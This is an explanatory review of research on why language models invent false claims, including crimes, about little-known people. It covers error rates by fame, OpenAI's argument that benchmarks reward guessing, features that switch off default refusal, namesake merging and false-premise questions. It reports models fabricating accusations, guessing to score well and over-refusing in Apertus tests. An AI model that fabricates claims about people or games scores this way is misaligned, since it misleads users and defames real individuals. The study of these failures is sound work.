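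Two papers study ordinary people directly. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) introduces LMP2, a tool that lets people see how strongly a model connects particular personal details with their name. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports on two studies with 458 participants. GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60 percent accuracy.

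This does not mean that GPT-4o had read about the participants, since a model can guess some features, such as a person's sex, from the name alone, and others from what is common in the population. A wrong prediction in such a test also does not show that a chatbot would volunteer the same false detail in conversation. The studies were about privacy, so they mainly measured how often the model was right, not how often it would make a false claim.

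No test published in 2026 appears to compare how often chatbots make false statements about well-known people and about people without a Wikipedia page. For people with a page, there is strong evidence that errors become more common as documentation gets thinner. It is reasonable to expect the same for people without one, but for current models this is an extrapolation, and the pattern could weaken or even reverse if models decline to answer more often.

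### Results that seem to disagree

Two studies from 2026 found that errors did not vary with frequency as one might expect. The one about people, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), introduces a test called Scientist QA, built from pairs of similar scientists with Wikipedia pages. Each of its 2,925 questions gives a model two scientists' names and a description that fits both, except for one fact that rules one of them out. The model has to choose the other.

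Models chose the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the more famous of the two. The researchers had suspected that models might choose the more famous name regardless of the decisive fact. They scored each scientist's fame by the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. GPT-5.2, set to think at length, chose wrongly in 8.2 percent of the questions in which the wrong scientist was more famous, and in 13.5 percent of the others. All eight combinations of model and setting showed the same pattern. Errors were also less common when at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1 percent for fame.

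This result is probably consistent with a link between obscurity and error. In the researchers' example, the model must pick the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, and the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. To answer correctly, the model must have learned that Einstein, the wrong candidate, did formulate it. A model is more likely to have learned the fact that rules out the wrong candidate when that candidate is famous. On this reading, the result is what one would expect from the earlier studies.

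Scientist QA does count against a different idea, that models tend to fill gaps with famous names. That idea would have easily explained why ChatGPT falsely named Mark Walters, a radio host with a large audience, as the defendant in a lawsuit. Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest that errors come instead from specific connections between a person and, for example, an institution or an award. This would also fit Walters, who had ties to the foundation that brought the lawsuit. But the models in the study chose between two given scientists, which is very different from inventing a defendant, and the researchers explicitly leave open-ended fabrication out of their conclusions.

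They also found many errors that missing knowledge didn't explain. When they asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist, Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think only briefly, often answered both questions correctly, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19 percent of those cases. Its errors almost disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles. Being well documented protects a person less if a model can state the relevant facts when asked but fail to use them.

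In the other study, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three models phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a catalogue that assigns a number to each medical concept. Between 14 and 19 percent of the models' codes did not exist in the current US edition. Models invented codes slightly less often for more common concepts, but the correlation, though statistically significant, was negligible at −0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one.

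A good reason not to apply this result to people is that Born and colleagues counted how often each concept occurred in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in the models' training data. A condition that doctors write about every day may rarely appear in public text next to its SNOMED number. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents containing both the subject and the answer, and nearly all of the codes could be rare by that measure.

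The result is still a useful warning about well-known people, because even someone mentioned in millions of documents can be lightly documented on a particular detail. Very few of those documents say where the person's grandmother was born or what part the person played in a minor court case.

### Error rates and error counts

The studies above all measure error rates, but the number of false answers also depends on how many questions users ask. The table below uses invented numbers for a chatbot that answers a million questions about people.

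| Invented group | People in the group | Questions asked | Error rate | False answers | False answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1,000 | 900,000 | 5% | 45,000 | 45 |
| Known in their field | 10,000 | 80,000 | 20% | 16,000 | 1.6 |
| Little-known | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 | 0.012 |

A question about a little-known person is 12 times as likely to get a false answer as one about a famous person. Yet famous people account for 62 percent of all false answers. The average famous person is the subject of 45 false answers, while most little-known people are the subject of none because nobody has asked about them.

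The figure that matters depends on who is using it. A company that wants to reduce the total number of false answers should work on questions about famous people. A landlord who types in an applicant's name needs to know the error rate for people like that applicant, which is 60 percent here. The consequences may also differ, because readers can easily find other texts about a celebrity, while a false answer about a private person may be the only description the landlord ever reads.

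The result depends on how many questions users ask about each group. If employers began checking every job applicant with the chatbot, and questions about little-known people rose from 20,000 to 100,000, false answers about them would rise to 60,000, more than the number about famous people. AI companies have the records that would show the real proportions. The names collected by Zhao and colleagues suggest that users often ask about subjects without a Wikipedia page, but the 52 percent is a share of distinct names rather than of questions, and it includes companies and products.

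We can use the results of Cheang and colleagues to estimate how many of these false answers are associated errors. Suppose the share is 29 percent for famous people, as in LLaMA's most-viewed group, and 1 percent for little-known people. There would then be about 13,000 associated errors about famous people and 120 about little-known ones. If role inversions follow the same pattern as other associated errors, most of them would concern well-known people, while fabrications would be spread much more widely.

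However, none of these studies counted accusations. A wrong birth date and a false murder conviction each count as one error, so a group with a high error rate may not have a high rate of damaging errors. The facts tested also differ from those in the real cases. When asked for a little-known person's father or spouse, LLaMA rarely drew on anything it had learned, presumably because it had learned almost nothing about that person's family. The two newspaper articles about Tilda Marrowby don't mention her father either, but a question about the harbour office, unlike one about her family, could lead a model to link her with the theft.

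## Why does a model answer when it knows almost nothing about the name?

A chatbot that has no record of Tilda Marrowby's date of birth may well give a date instead of saying "I don't know". One reason is that a model trained to imitate text learns to state birthdays as confidently as the text does. Developers then compare models on tests, most of which reward lucky guesses. Experiments on the inner workings of a few models also suggest that a name that merely looks familiar can switch off a model's default refusal to answer.

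Asking a model to be careful does not always prevent wrong answers. In an example from OpenAI's paper on hallucinations, a model was told to give Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave three wrong dates.

### Facts that appear only once

The paper's statistical argument is about base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. It concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

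A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. Suppose the data contain only ten statements about birthdays: five about Albert Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one about each of two local officials' birthdays. The officials' birthdays are singletons, so the singleton rate is 2 out of 10, or 20 percent.

The mathematician Alan Turing found that this rate estimates how much is still missing. If 20 percent of the statements so far are one-offs, then roughly 20 percent of further statements will be about people whose birthdays have not come up yet. (Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate, but training data contain many more.) The model has learned nothing about those birthdays and cannot work them out from a pattern, so any date it gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it gives a date as often as ordinary text does, about 20 percent of its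 answers will be wrong.

The singletons matter because they indicate how many other people's birthdays are missing from the training data. The errors need not be about the singletons themselves, since a model might memorise a date it has seen once. Marrowby's job appears in two newspaper articles but her birthday appears in none, so hers is one of the missing birthdays.

### From judging text to generating it

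To turn this into a theorem, the paper relates generating text to an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. For birthdays, the argument goes as follows:

1. Divide the plausible answers about each person into valid and false ones. There are 364 false dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".
2. Set up a test in which half of the answers come from the training data, which the paper assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are false dates picked at random. The task is to tell which is which.
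3. Use the language model as the judge. If it gives an answer a probability above 1/364, count that as a verdict of "valid".
4. Look at the judge's mistakes. Any false date that it accepts is also one that the model will generate more than once in 364 attempts.

A model that often accepts false dates must therefore also generate them often. In symbols:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

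The factor of 2 is there because false dates make up only half of the test. The next term is 2/364 for birthdays, or about half a percent. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model generates answers above the threshold and how often such answers occur in the training text.

The paper argues that δ should be small after pretraining. If a model gave these answers too much or too little probability overall, simply scaling the probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training should already have made that adjustment. Consistent with this, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

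For a birthday that never appeared in training, the judge can't tell the right date from a wrong one and misjudges about half of the answers. The formula then implies that nearly all of the dates the model generates are wrong. Training data contain some birthdays and lack others, and for that mixture the paper proves this bound:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements and ln is the natural logarithm. The bound holds with at least 99 percent probability over the random choice of birthdays and training statements.

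With a singleton rate of 20 percent and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7 percent for a million birthday statements, 18 percent for a hundred million, and 18.9 percent for a billion. The usual summary, that 20 percent singletons imply errors on at least about 20 percent of such facts, is therefore accurate only for very large collections. For these, the bound is also close to the best possible, because the paper describes a calibrated method whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate.

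### What the bound leaves open

The 20 percent error rate is an average that weights each question by how often the fact appears in the training text, so a question about Einstein counts for much more than one about a local official. Nearly all of the errors are about people whose birthdays are missing from that text. If an employer asked only about such people, far more than 20 percent of the model's answers would be wrong.

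The theorem also requires facts that are random and independent from one person to the next. Criminal records don't meet this requirement, because most people have no convictions, and a model that always answered "no" would usually be right. A yes-or-no question also has only one false answer, so the term 2/364 becomes 2/1 and the bound falls below zero, where it guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore explains well why a model gives a stranger the wrong birthday, but it is a much weaker explanation of why a model would invent a crime.

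The bound also doesn't guarantee errors from a model that abstains. "I don't know" counts as a valid answer, so a model that gave it for every missing birthday would make no errors about them. But it would no longer match its training text, in which writers mostly state birthdays and seldom say they don't know one. Its δ would be large, and subtracting a large δ leaves no guaranteed errors. The paper's example is a system that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it imitates human writing poorly.

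Imitating text is the goal only in pretraining. Later training can reward a model for declining to answer, and developers do use it that way, so the statistical argument can't explain on its own why finished chatbots still guess.

### Tests that reward a guess

OpenAI attributes the remaining guesses to developers training and selecting models to do well on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing a birthday at random therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Of ten widely used benchmarks that OpenAI examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

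The paper proposes stating in each question how sure the model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent and 9 points at 90 percent.

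The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini show how much the scoring matters. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others show scores for the same answers under different penalties.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with 1 point off per wrong answer | −51 | −4 |
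| Score with 9 points off per wrong answer | −651 | −212 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher when there is no penalty for wrong answers, but far lower with any penalty in the table. With any of those penalties, both models also score below zero, which is what a model that always abstained would get. The models might have answered differently if the questions had mentioned a penalty.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report from April 2025, gives results on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about publicly known facts about people. The hallucination rate was 16 percent for the older o1, 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini. Yet o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59 percent against 47 percent. OpenAI attributed the rise in both accuracy and hallucination to o3 making more claims overall. Accuracy was lowest for o4-mini, at 36 percent.

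These comparisons are consistent with the incentive argument but can't establish it, because the models also differ in size and training. OpenAI itself writes that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. To check the argument directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess about unfamiliar names.

### How much do current models guess?

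The AA-Omniscience benchmark provides more recent figures. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This matches the 1-point penalty in the table, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, so a model that makes few errors overall can still have a high rate.

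Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the lead of Anthropic's models to their low hallucination rate, and the high positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had scored above zero.

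Scores have risen a lot since then. On the original 6,000 questions, GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, according to *AA-Omniscience*. The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon still leads that version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The leading models get their scores in very different ways. Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score of 46 means it answered another 22 percent wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69 percent. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with its net score, this implies it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but when it lacks the right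 answer it usually gives a wrong one, while Carbon usually doesn't.

These rates may not apply to questions about people like Marrowby, because a model may be more likely to decline to answer about a private person than about a point of law.

A small model can have a low hallucination rate. The very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1 percent. OpenAI explains that a small model that has learned no Māori can simply abstain on a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some must work out whether it has learned enough to answer.

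Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also describes hallucination as markedly improved compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, includes a test closer to the situation of little-known people. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the test's creators collected them, and the model had to answer in 12 languages. Mythos Preview answered 12.1 percent of the questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2 percent.

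Developers also have more reason to discourage guessing than they did in 2025. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience among the ten tests in version 4.2 of its main model ranking. This builds the penalty into a ranking that companies already care about, as OpenAI recommended in its paper.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Even a model with the right incentives has to detect that it lacks an answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) investigates how models do this, using the internals of three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

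As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break such a list into a small number of components called features. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or tone.

Researchers asked language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the main "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the main "unknown" feature to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

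To test whether the features affect answers, the researchers changed the strength of each one while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing its influence from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, then invented an answer after the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

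The features also changed how the model looked up facts. The parts of its attention mechanism that pass on information about a name attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "known" feature increased this attention, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced it, even for famous names. But if the model hasn't stored the fact, more attention retrieves nothing useful, and the model still produces an answer.

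Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 2025. Features that represent being unable to answer seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognise the name, so these features stayed active and it declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features linked to his name suppressed the refusal and the model answered "basketball". When they artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

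In the experiment closest to the case of a half-familiar name, researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. It declined the same request about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about him too.

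This suggests that recognising a name can suppress the model's default refusal before the model has found the particular fact it was asked for. The model then completes the answer with something plausible, which in Karpathy's case was a well-known paper from his own field.

The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* extends this work beyond English and offers some further support. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but the features for known names still influenced its answer in the usual way. Recognising a name therefore appears to be at least partly separate from having the right facts about it.

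### How far does this evidence go?

Changing these features changed small models' answers in experiments that used randomly chosen features as a comparison, which is good evidence that the features influence refusal in those models. But Ferrando and colleagues used a strong intervention, adding a signal about twice as large as the model's normal internal state, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models. Anthropic's researchers also needed unusually strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

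There is less evidence about half-familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, though these are the most relevant names here. The explanation therefore rests largely on one question about Karpathy, who is much better documented than most private citizens. Neither group tested accusations, and current models are far larger and may work differently.

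If the mechanism operates in other chatbots, the people most at risk may be those whose names appear often in text that contains little about them. Martin Bernklau, the court reporter with many bylines, fits that description. Someone with an unfamiliar name might be safer, because the default refusal would stay in place. Marrowby is somewhere in between, and it is unclear whether two newspaper articles would be enough to make her name look familiar.

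## Why do invented biographies turn to crime, and whose details do they borrow?

When a model writes a biography for an unfamiliar name instead of abstaining, experiments suggest that it takes details from the wording of the question, which may already assume a crime, and from other people, especially those with the same name. Crime reports are a plausible third source because they are one of the few kinds of text that mention private people by their full names, but there is little direct evidence for this.

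### The texts that name private people

Private people's full names appear in obituaries, race results, company registers, and police and court reports. A model that has learned nothing about Tilda Marrowby may answer "Who is Tilda Marrowby?" by drawing on the kinds of text in which unfamiliar names usually appear, and some of those are about crime.

A conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents are crime reports, and that 60 percent of the crime reports give a private person's full name, but only 2 percent of the other documents do.

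| Invented documents | Crime reports | Others | Share that are crime reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Those that name a private person | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Those that also contain a phrase like "a 34-year-old man from" | 30 | 10 | 75% |

The name alone raises the share from 1 to 23 percent. The last row assumes that the phrase occurs in half of the remaining crime reports and 5 percent of the other documents. So if an answer opened like a news report, a crime would be far more likely to follow.

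The chance of a false accusation would be lower than these percentages, because crime reports also name victims and witnesses, and because models often decline to answer. If half of the people named were suspects and the model declined to answer four questions in five, roughly 2 percent of questions about innocent people would produce a false accusation.

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) observe that false reports of crimes contain what a real report would, including invented quotations and invented articles from reputable sources. This gives some support to the idea that a name alone can prompt a model to write a crime report, since models have clearly learned the form, but it doesn't show that a name is enough. Showing that would require counting the kinds of text in which private names occur in a model's training data and comparing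 them with the model's answers, which Henderson and colleagues did not do.

Crimes may be common among the known cases only because harmless errors rarely get reported. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, describe a rare exception. A website attributed a quotation about robots replacing actors to Reuben Binns, an AI researcher at Oxford. Binns did not recall ever speaking to the site, which also wrongly placed him at Cambridge. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model produced the quotation. Such a mild error probably entered the literature only because Binns was writing about the subject.

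Suppose 50 of 1,000 false biographies contain a false crime. If people report one in five of those and one in 500 of the rest, they will report ten false crimes and about two other errors. False crimes would then make up about five-sixths of the reports but only 5 percent of the false biographies.

No published study appears to have measured what share of false biographies is damaging. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a figure of 6 percent for "ethical violations", including defamation, but that figure covers hallucinations of all kinds, and the category also includes wrong refund advice and nonexistent court decisions. None of the errors that Monperrus found about himself involved a crime, but he is only one person, and a researcher's name may lead a model to draw on academic profiles instead of crime reports.

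### Questions that already contain the accusation

Some users ask about crime directly. When Henderson and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 such a question about Mark Lemley, a law professor and one of their co-authors, it falsely answered that he was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Version 4.0 did not make this error. The researchers suggest that the model associated Lemley with trade secrets because he has written academic articles about them. If so, it took the idea of wrongdoing from the question and the details from his work.

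*Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) defines a false-premise question as one that takes a false fact for granted, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" Similarly, "What crimes did Tilda Marrowby commit?" assumes that she committed some, whereas "Did Tilda Marrowby commit a crime?" does not. The models in the study could usually identify a fact as false, yet still failed questions that assumed it.

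Everyday misconceptions are harder to spot than absurd assumptions, such as that the sun has eyes. *CREPE* (2022) collected questions from Reddit and found false assumptions in over a quarter of them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used these questions to test several open models, which answered the flawed ones just as fluently as the sound ones. Asking a model to check the question first helped little. On a scale where 1 means sound, Qwen2.5-7B rated the sound questions 0.93 on average and the flawed ones 0.84.

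Models differ a good deal in how often they invent answers to questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on the user's own device did so for 69 percent of 110 such questions, while three comparable models did so for between 7 and 26 percent. Larger models also have trouble with false premises in technical fields. In *Quantum-Audit* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80 percent of ordinary open-ended questions about quantum computing, but only 66 percent of those with a false premise.

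Having the model extract each assumption from a question and check it before answering catches false assumptions but also rejects many true ones, as Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. One test used 300 true and 300 false assumptions built from Wikidata, and the models couldn't look anything up. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 277 of the false assumptions but accepted only 222 of the true ones. Llama-3-8B rejected 288 and accepted just 68. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers tend to reject whatever they can't confirm.

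They also found a false assumption in about 13 of 100 real questions to chatbots. When they weighted the results by that rate, plain answering still performed best overall, even though it rarely rejects a false assumption.

That average treats all errors as equally serious. Such a checker would probably reject the assumption that Marrowby is a thief, but it might also reject the true assumption that she kept the harbour office's books. Wrongly denying that a private person held a job is usually much less harmful than wrongly confirming that they committed a crime, so when a question assumes wrongdoing, a bias towards rejection could be justified despite the true assumptions it rejects.

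### Two people in one biography

A biography that mixes up two people can consist entirely of true statements. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer born in 1936 and a man from American football who died in 1970. A Llama model gave both dates in a single biography, which falsely implied that the swimmer had died at about 34.

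Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, a search program retrieved five Wikipedia passages, and the models had to write a biography using only those passages. The passage titles often contained a label such as "(Swimmer)", so the models had the information to tell the people apart.

Human annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models using two methods. FActScore, developed by Min and colleagues, accepts a statement if anything in Wikipedia supports it. D-FActScore groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks each group against a single person's page.

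| Model | Supported by any page (FActScore) | Supported by the right person's page (D-FActScore) | People a reader would see | People actually mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023 version) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. ChatGPT usually wrote separate descriptions of the namesakes, while Llama tended to merge them into one person. Llama scored higher than Tulu on the first measure but lower on the second, because it copied sentences well but was bad at matching them to the right person. In an automatic version of the test, a Llama model with 70 billion weights did little better than the one with 13 billion.

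These models are old, and newer ones may be better at telling namesakes apart when the passages are clearly labeled. But Wikipedia is also an easier source than newspapers, where articles about two women named Tilda Marrowby would have no such labels.

A model can make the same mistake from memory. Hu and colleagues extracted facts from GPT-5.1, including that Eleonora Gonzaga influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. This was true of his mother, but their software merged her with another Eleonora Gonzaga, a Holy Roman Empress who lived a century later. This can also happen when names are similar but not identical. *When Names Cross Scripts* also included seven pairs of different people whose names looked alike, and every model got all seven wrong when given only the names.

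### When common facts displace rare ones

If two people share a name and one is much better documented, a model is more likely to give that person's details to the lesser-known one than the reverse. The best experimental evidence for this comes from research on *knowledge overshadowing*, where a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording.

Zhang, Li and colleagues first noticed the effect in OLMo, a model family with public training data (*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2024). When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model responded to "AI scientists" but not to "female", and included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, in its list. By their count, the training data contained 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones.

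To isolate the effect of frequency, they trained models on made-up facts:

1. They wrote questions that shared most of their wording but had different answers. For example, "Where did this event happen?" might have one answer for most events and another for a few.
2. They included the common answer 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as often as the rare one.
3. After training, they asked the rare questions and counted how often a model falsely gave the common answer.
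4. They divided this rate by how often the model gave the common answer where it was correct.

The result is the relative hallucination rate. A model that gave the common answer to 45 percent of the rare questions and 90 percent of the common ones would have a rate of 50 percent. The table shows the rates for the questions about places.

| Model | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
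| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-410m | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

All the training statements were consistent with one another, so the errors did not come from false statements in the data. The data included the rarer answers, but the models often gave the common one.

In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, proposed a formula for this rise:

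relative hallucination rate = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P₀ are constants that depend on the model and task. Each tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the rate, about 23 for Llama-2-7B in the table. For that model, the formula predicts rates of 60 percent at 25 to 1 and 67 percent at 50 to 1, very close to the measured values. It fits GPT-J less well.

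The rate also rose when the wording the two questions shared was longer relative to the words that distinguished them. In the follow-up's example, a model was asked to name a famous singer in North Korea and wrongly answered Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. Only one of the prompt's seven tokens, "singer", ruled him out.

There might be another Tilda Marrowby, who was convicted of a crime and has 100 articles about her for every one about the bookkeeper. If a user asks, "What is Tilda Marrowby, the bookkeeper, known for?", only the word "bookkeeper" identifies the right woman, and the model might ignore it, as OLMo ignored "female". This is an extrapolation, because neither study tested people who share a name.

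Some evidence does come from real names. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) found that models tend to choose the more popular meaning of an ambiguous name. When asked for Boeing's date of birth, they never treated Boeing as a person, because the company is much better known than its founder. For Tesla, they gave the inventor's birthday. In *You are grounded!* (2020), researchers gave the model GPT-2 XL only first names. It supplied the surname of a prominent person for all but one of them, and completed "Richard" to the full name of a white supremacist.

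Retrieval seems to make models less likely to favour the most famous person with a given name. When the retrieved passages covered several people with the same name but the biography described only one, Chiang and Lee found that the models chose the most popular person in only 45 to 55 percent of cases. A famous criminal with the same name is therefore probably a greater danger when a chatbot answers from what it learned in training. When it searches first, more depends on which pages the search returns.

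It is unclear how strong overshadowing is in current chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that it got worse as models grew, but their largest model had only 13 billion weights. In Scientist QA, much newer models chose the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the more famous one, which looks like the opposite of overshadowing. But the two scientists had different names, and overshadowing should be strongest when the names are the same.

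### Does it matter whose name it sounds like?

First names also suggest a person's gender or ethnicity, and a model could link some groups with crime more than others. When *What's in a Name?* (2024) varied the names in prompts, names associated with white men led to the most favourable predictions and names associated with Black women to the least favourable. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) found that models represent some first names better than others even when the names have similar social associations, so part of any difference between names may come from the model's vocabulary.

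Neither study counted false criminal claims. Researchers could test for them directly by asking a model "Who is [full name]?" about many invented people, changing only what the name suggests about the person, and comparing how often the answers contain a crime. They would also need to count how often the model declines to answer, since a model that answered more often about one group would make more false accusations about that group even if the same share of its answers about each group contained a crime.

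### Asking a model about private people

The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities, have tested what it says about private people before release. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists two prompts for the first version. One asks what the model knows about a named person. The other gives the person a prominent position at a known institution and asks, "What lawsuits is (s)he under?" This second prompt could produce a false accusation because it presupposes that the person is being sued.

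The first version consistently refused to give information about private people in all the languages tested, but it refused less reliably when a person's name resembled a public figure's. This fits the idea that a familiar name can weaken a model's default refusal. It also means the people most at risk of being confused with someone famous had the least protection.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, 2026) repeated the exercise for version 1.5 in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Results varied widely between languages and names. The model refused the vast majority of requests, and when it answered, it added disclaimers or gave details that did not reasonably point to a real person. When a prompt assumed a lawsuit that did not exist, the model almost always rejected the assumption, except in Serbian, which the developers had chosen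 as a language with relatively little training text.

The developers tested by hand and gave no counts, so an error rate can't be calculated from these results. The refusals may also reflect caution about sensitive topics in general, rather than specific protection for private people. On a set of prompts designed to reveal excessive refusal, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model refused 3.6 percent after the first stage of later training and 81.5 percent in its final form, though the developers note that some of those prompts deserve a refusal.

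## Do language models keep track of who did what to whom in the text they read?

Large language models usually get the roles right when a text states them in short, plain sentences. They make more mistakes when one sentence combines two people with two actions, and some models also replace an unlikely event with a more likely one. No published test appears to measure how often current models swap roles when they summarise long articles or merge several, although search products routinely use models for both tasks.

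If a chatbot is given a correct newspaper article about Tilda Marrowby reporting a theft to the police and still falsely names her as the thief, the model made the error while processing the article.

### Agents and patients

In "The lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is the agent (the one who saves) and the author is the patient (the one who is saved). Linguists call these parts thematic roles. The sentence is reversible because "The author saved the lawyer" is just as plausible, so general knowledge about lawyers and authors doesn't help a reader work out who saved whom. Because balls don't kick, general knowledge does help with "The boy kicked the ball".

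Word order alone doesn't show who did what to whom either. An active sentence puts the agent first, but the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer" puts the patient first. Only the verb form and the word "by" mark the difference.

Many sentences about wrongdoing are reversible. A bookkeeper can report a manager or be reported by one. Adding two words to "Marrowby reported the manager" gives "Marrowby was reported by the manager", which changes Marrowby from a whistleblower to a suspect.

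### Similar sentences with opposite roles

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning to predict words is enough for a model to represent thematic roles. They used four models that had only been pretrained. BERT and GPT-2 Small have just over 100 million weights each, Llama 2 has 7 billion, and Persimmon has 8 billion. Unlike the others, BERT predicts missing words from the text on both sides.

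The first experiment started from 94 active sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". The researchers wrote four variants of each:

| | Same structure | Different structure |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
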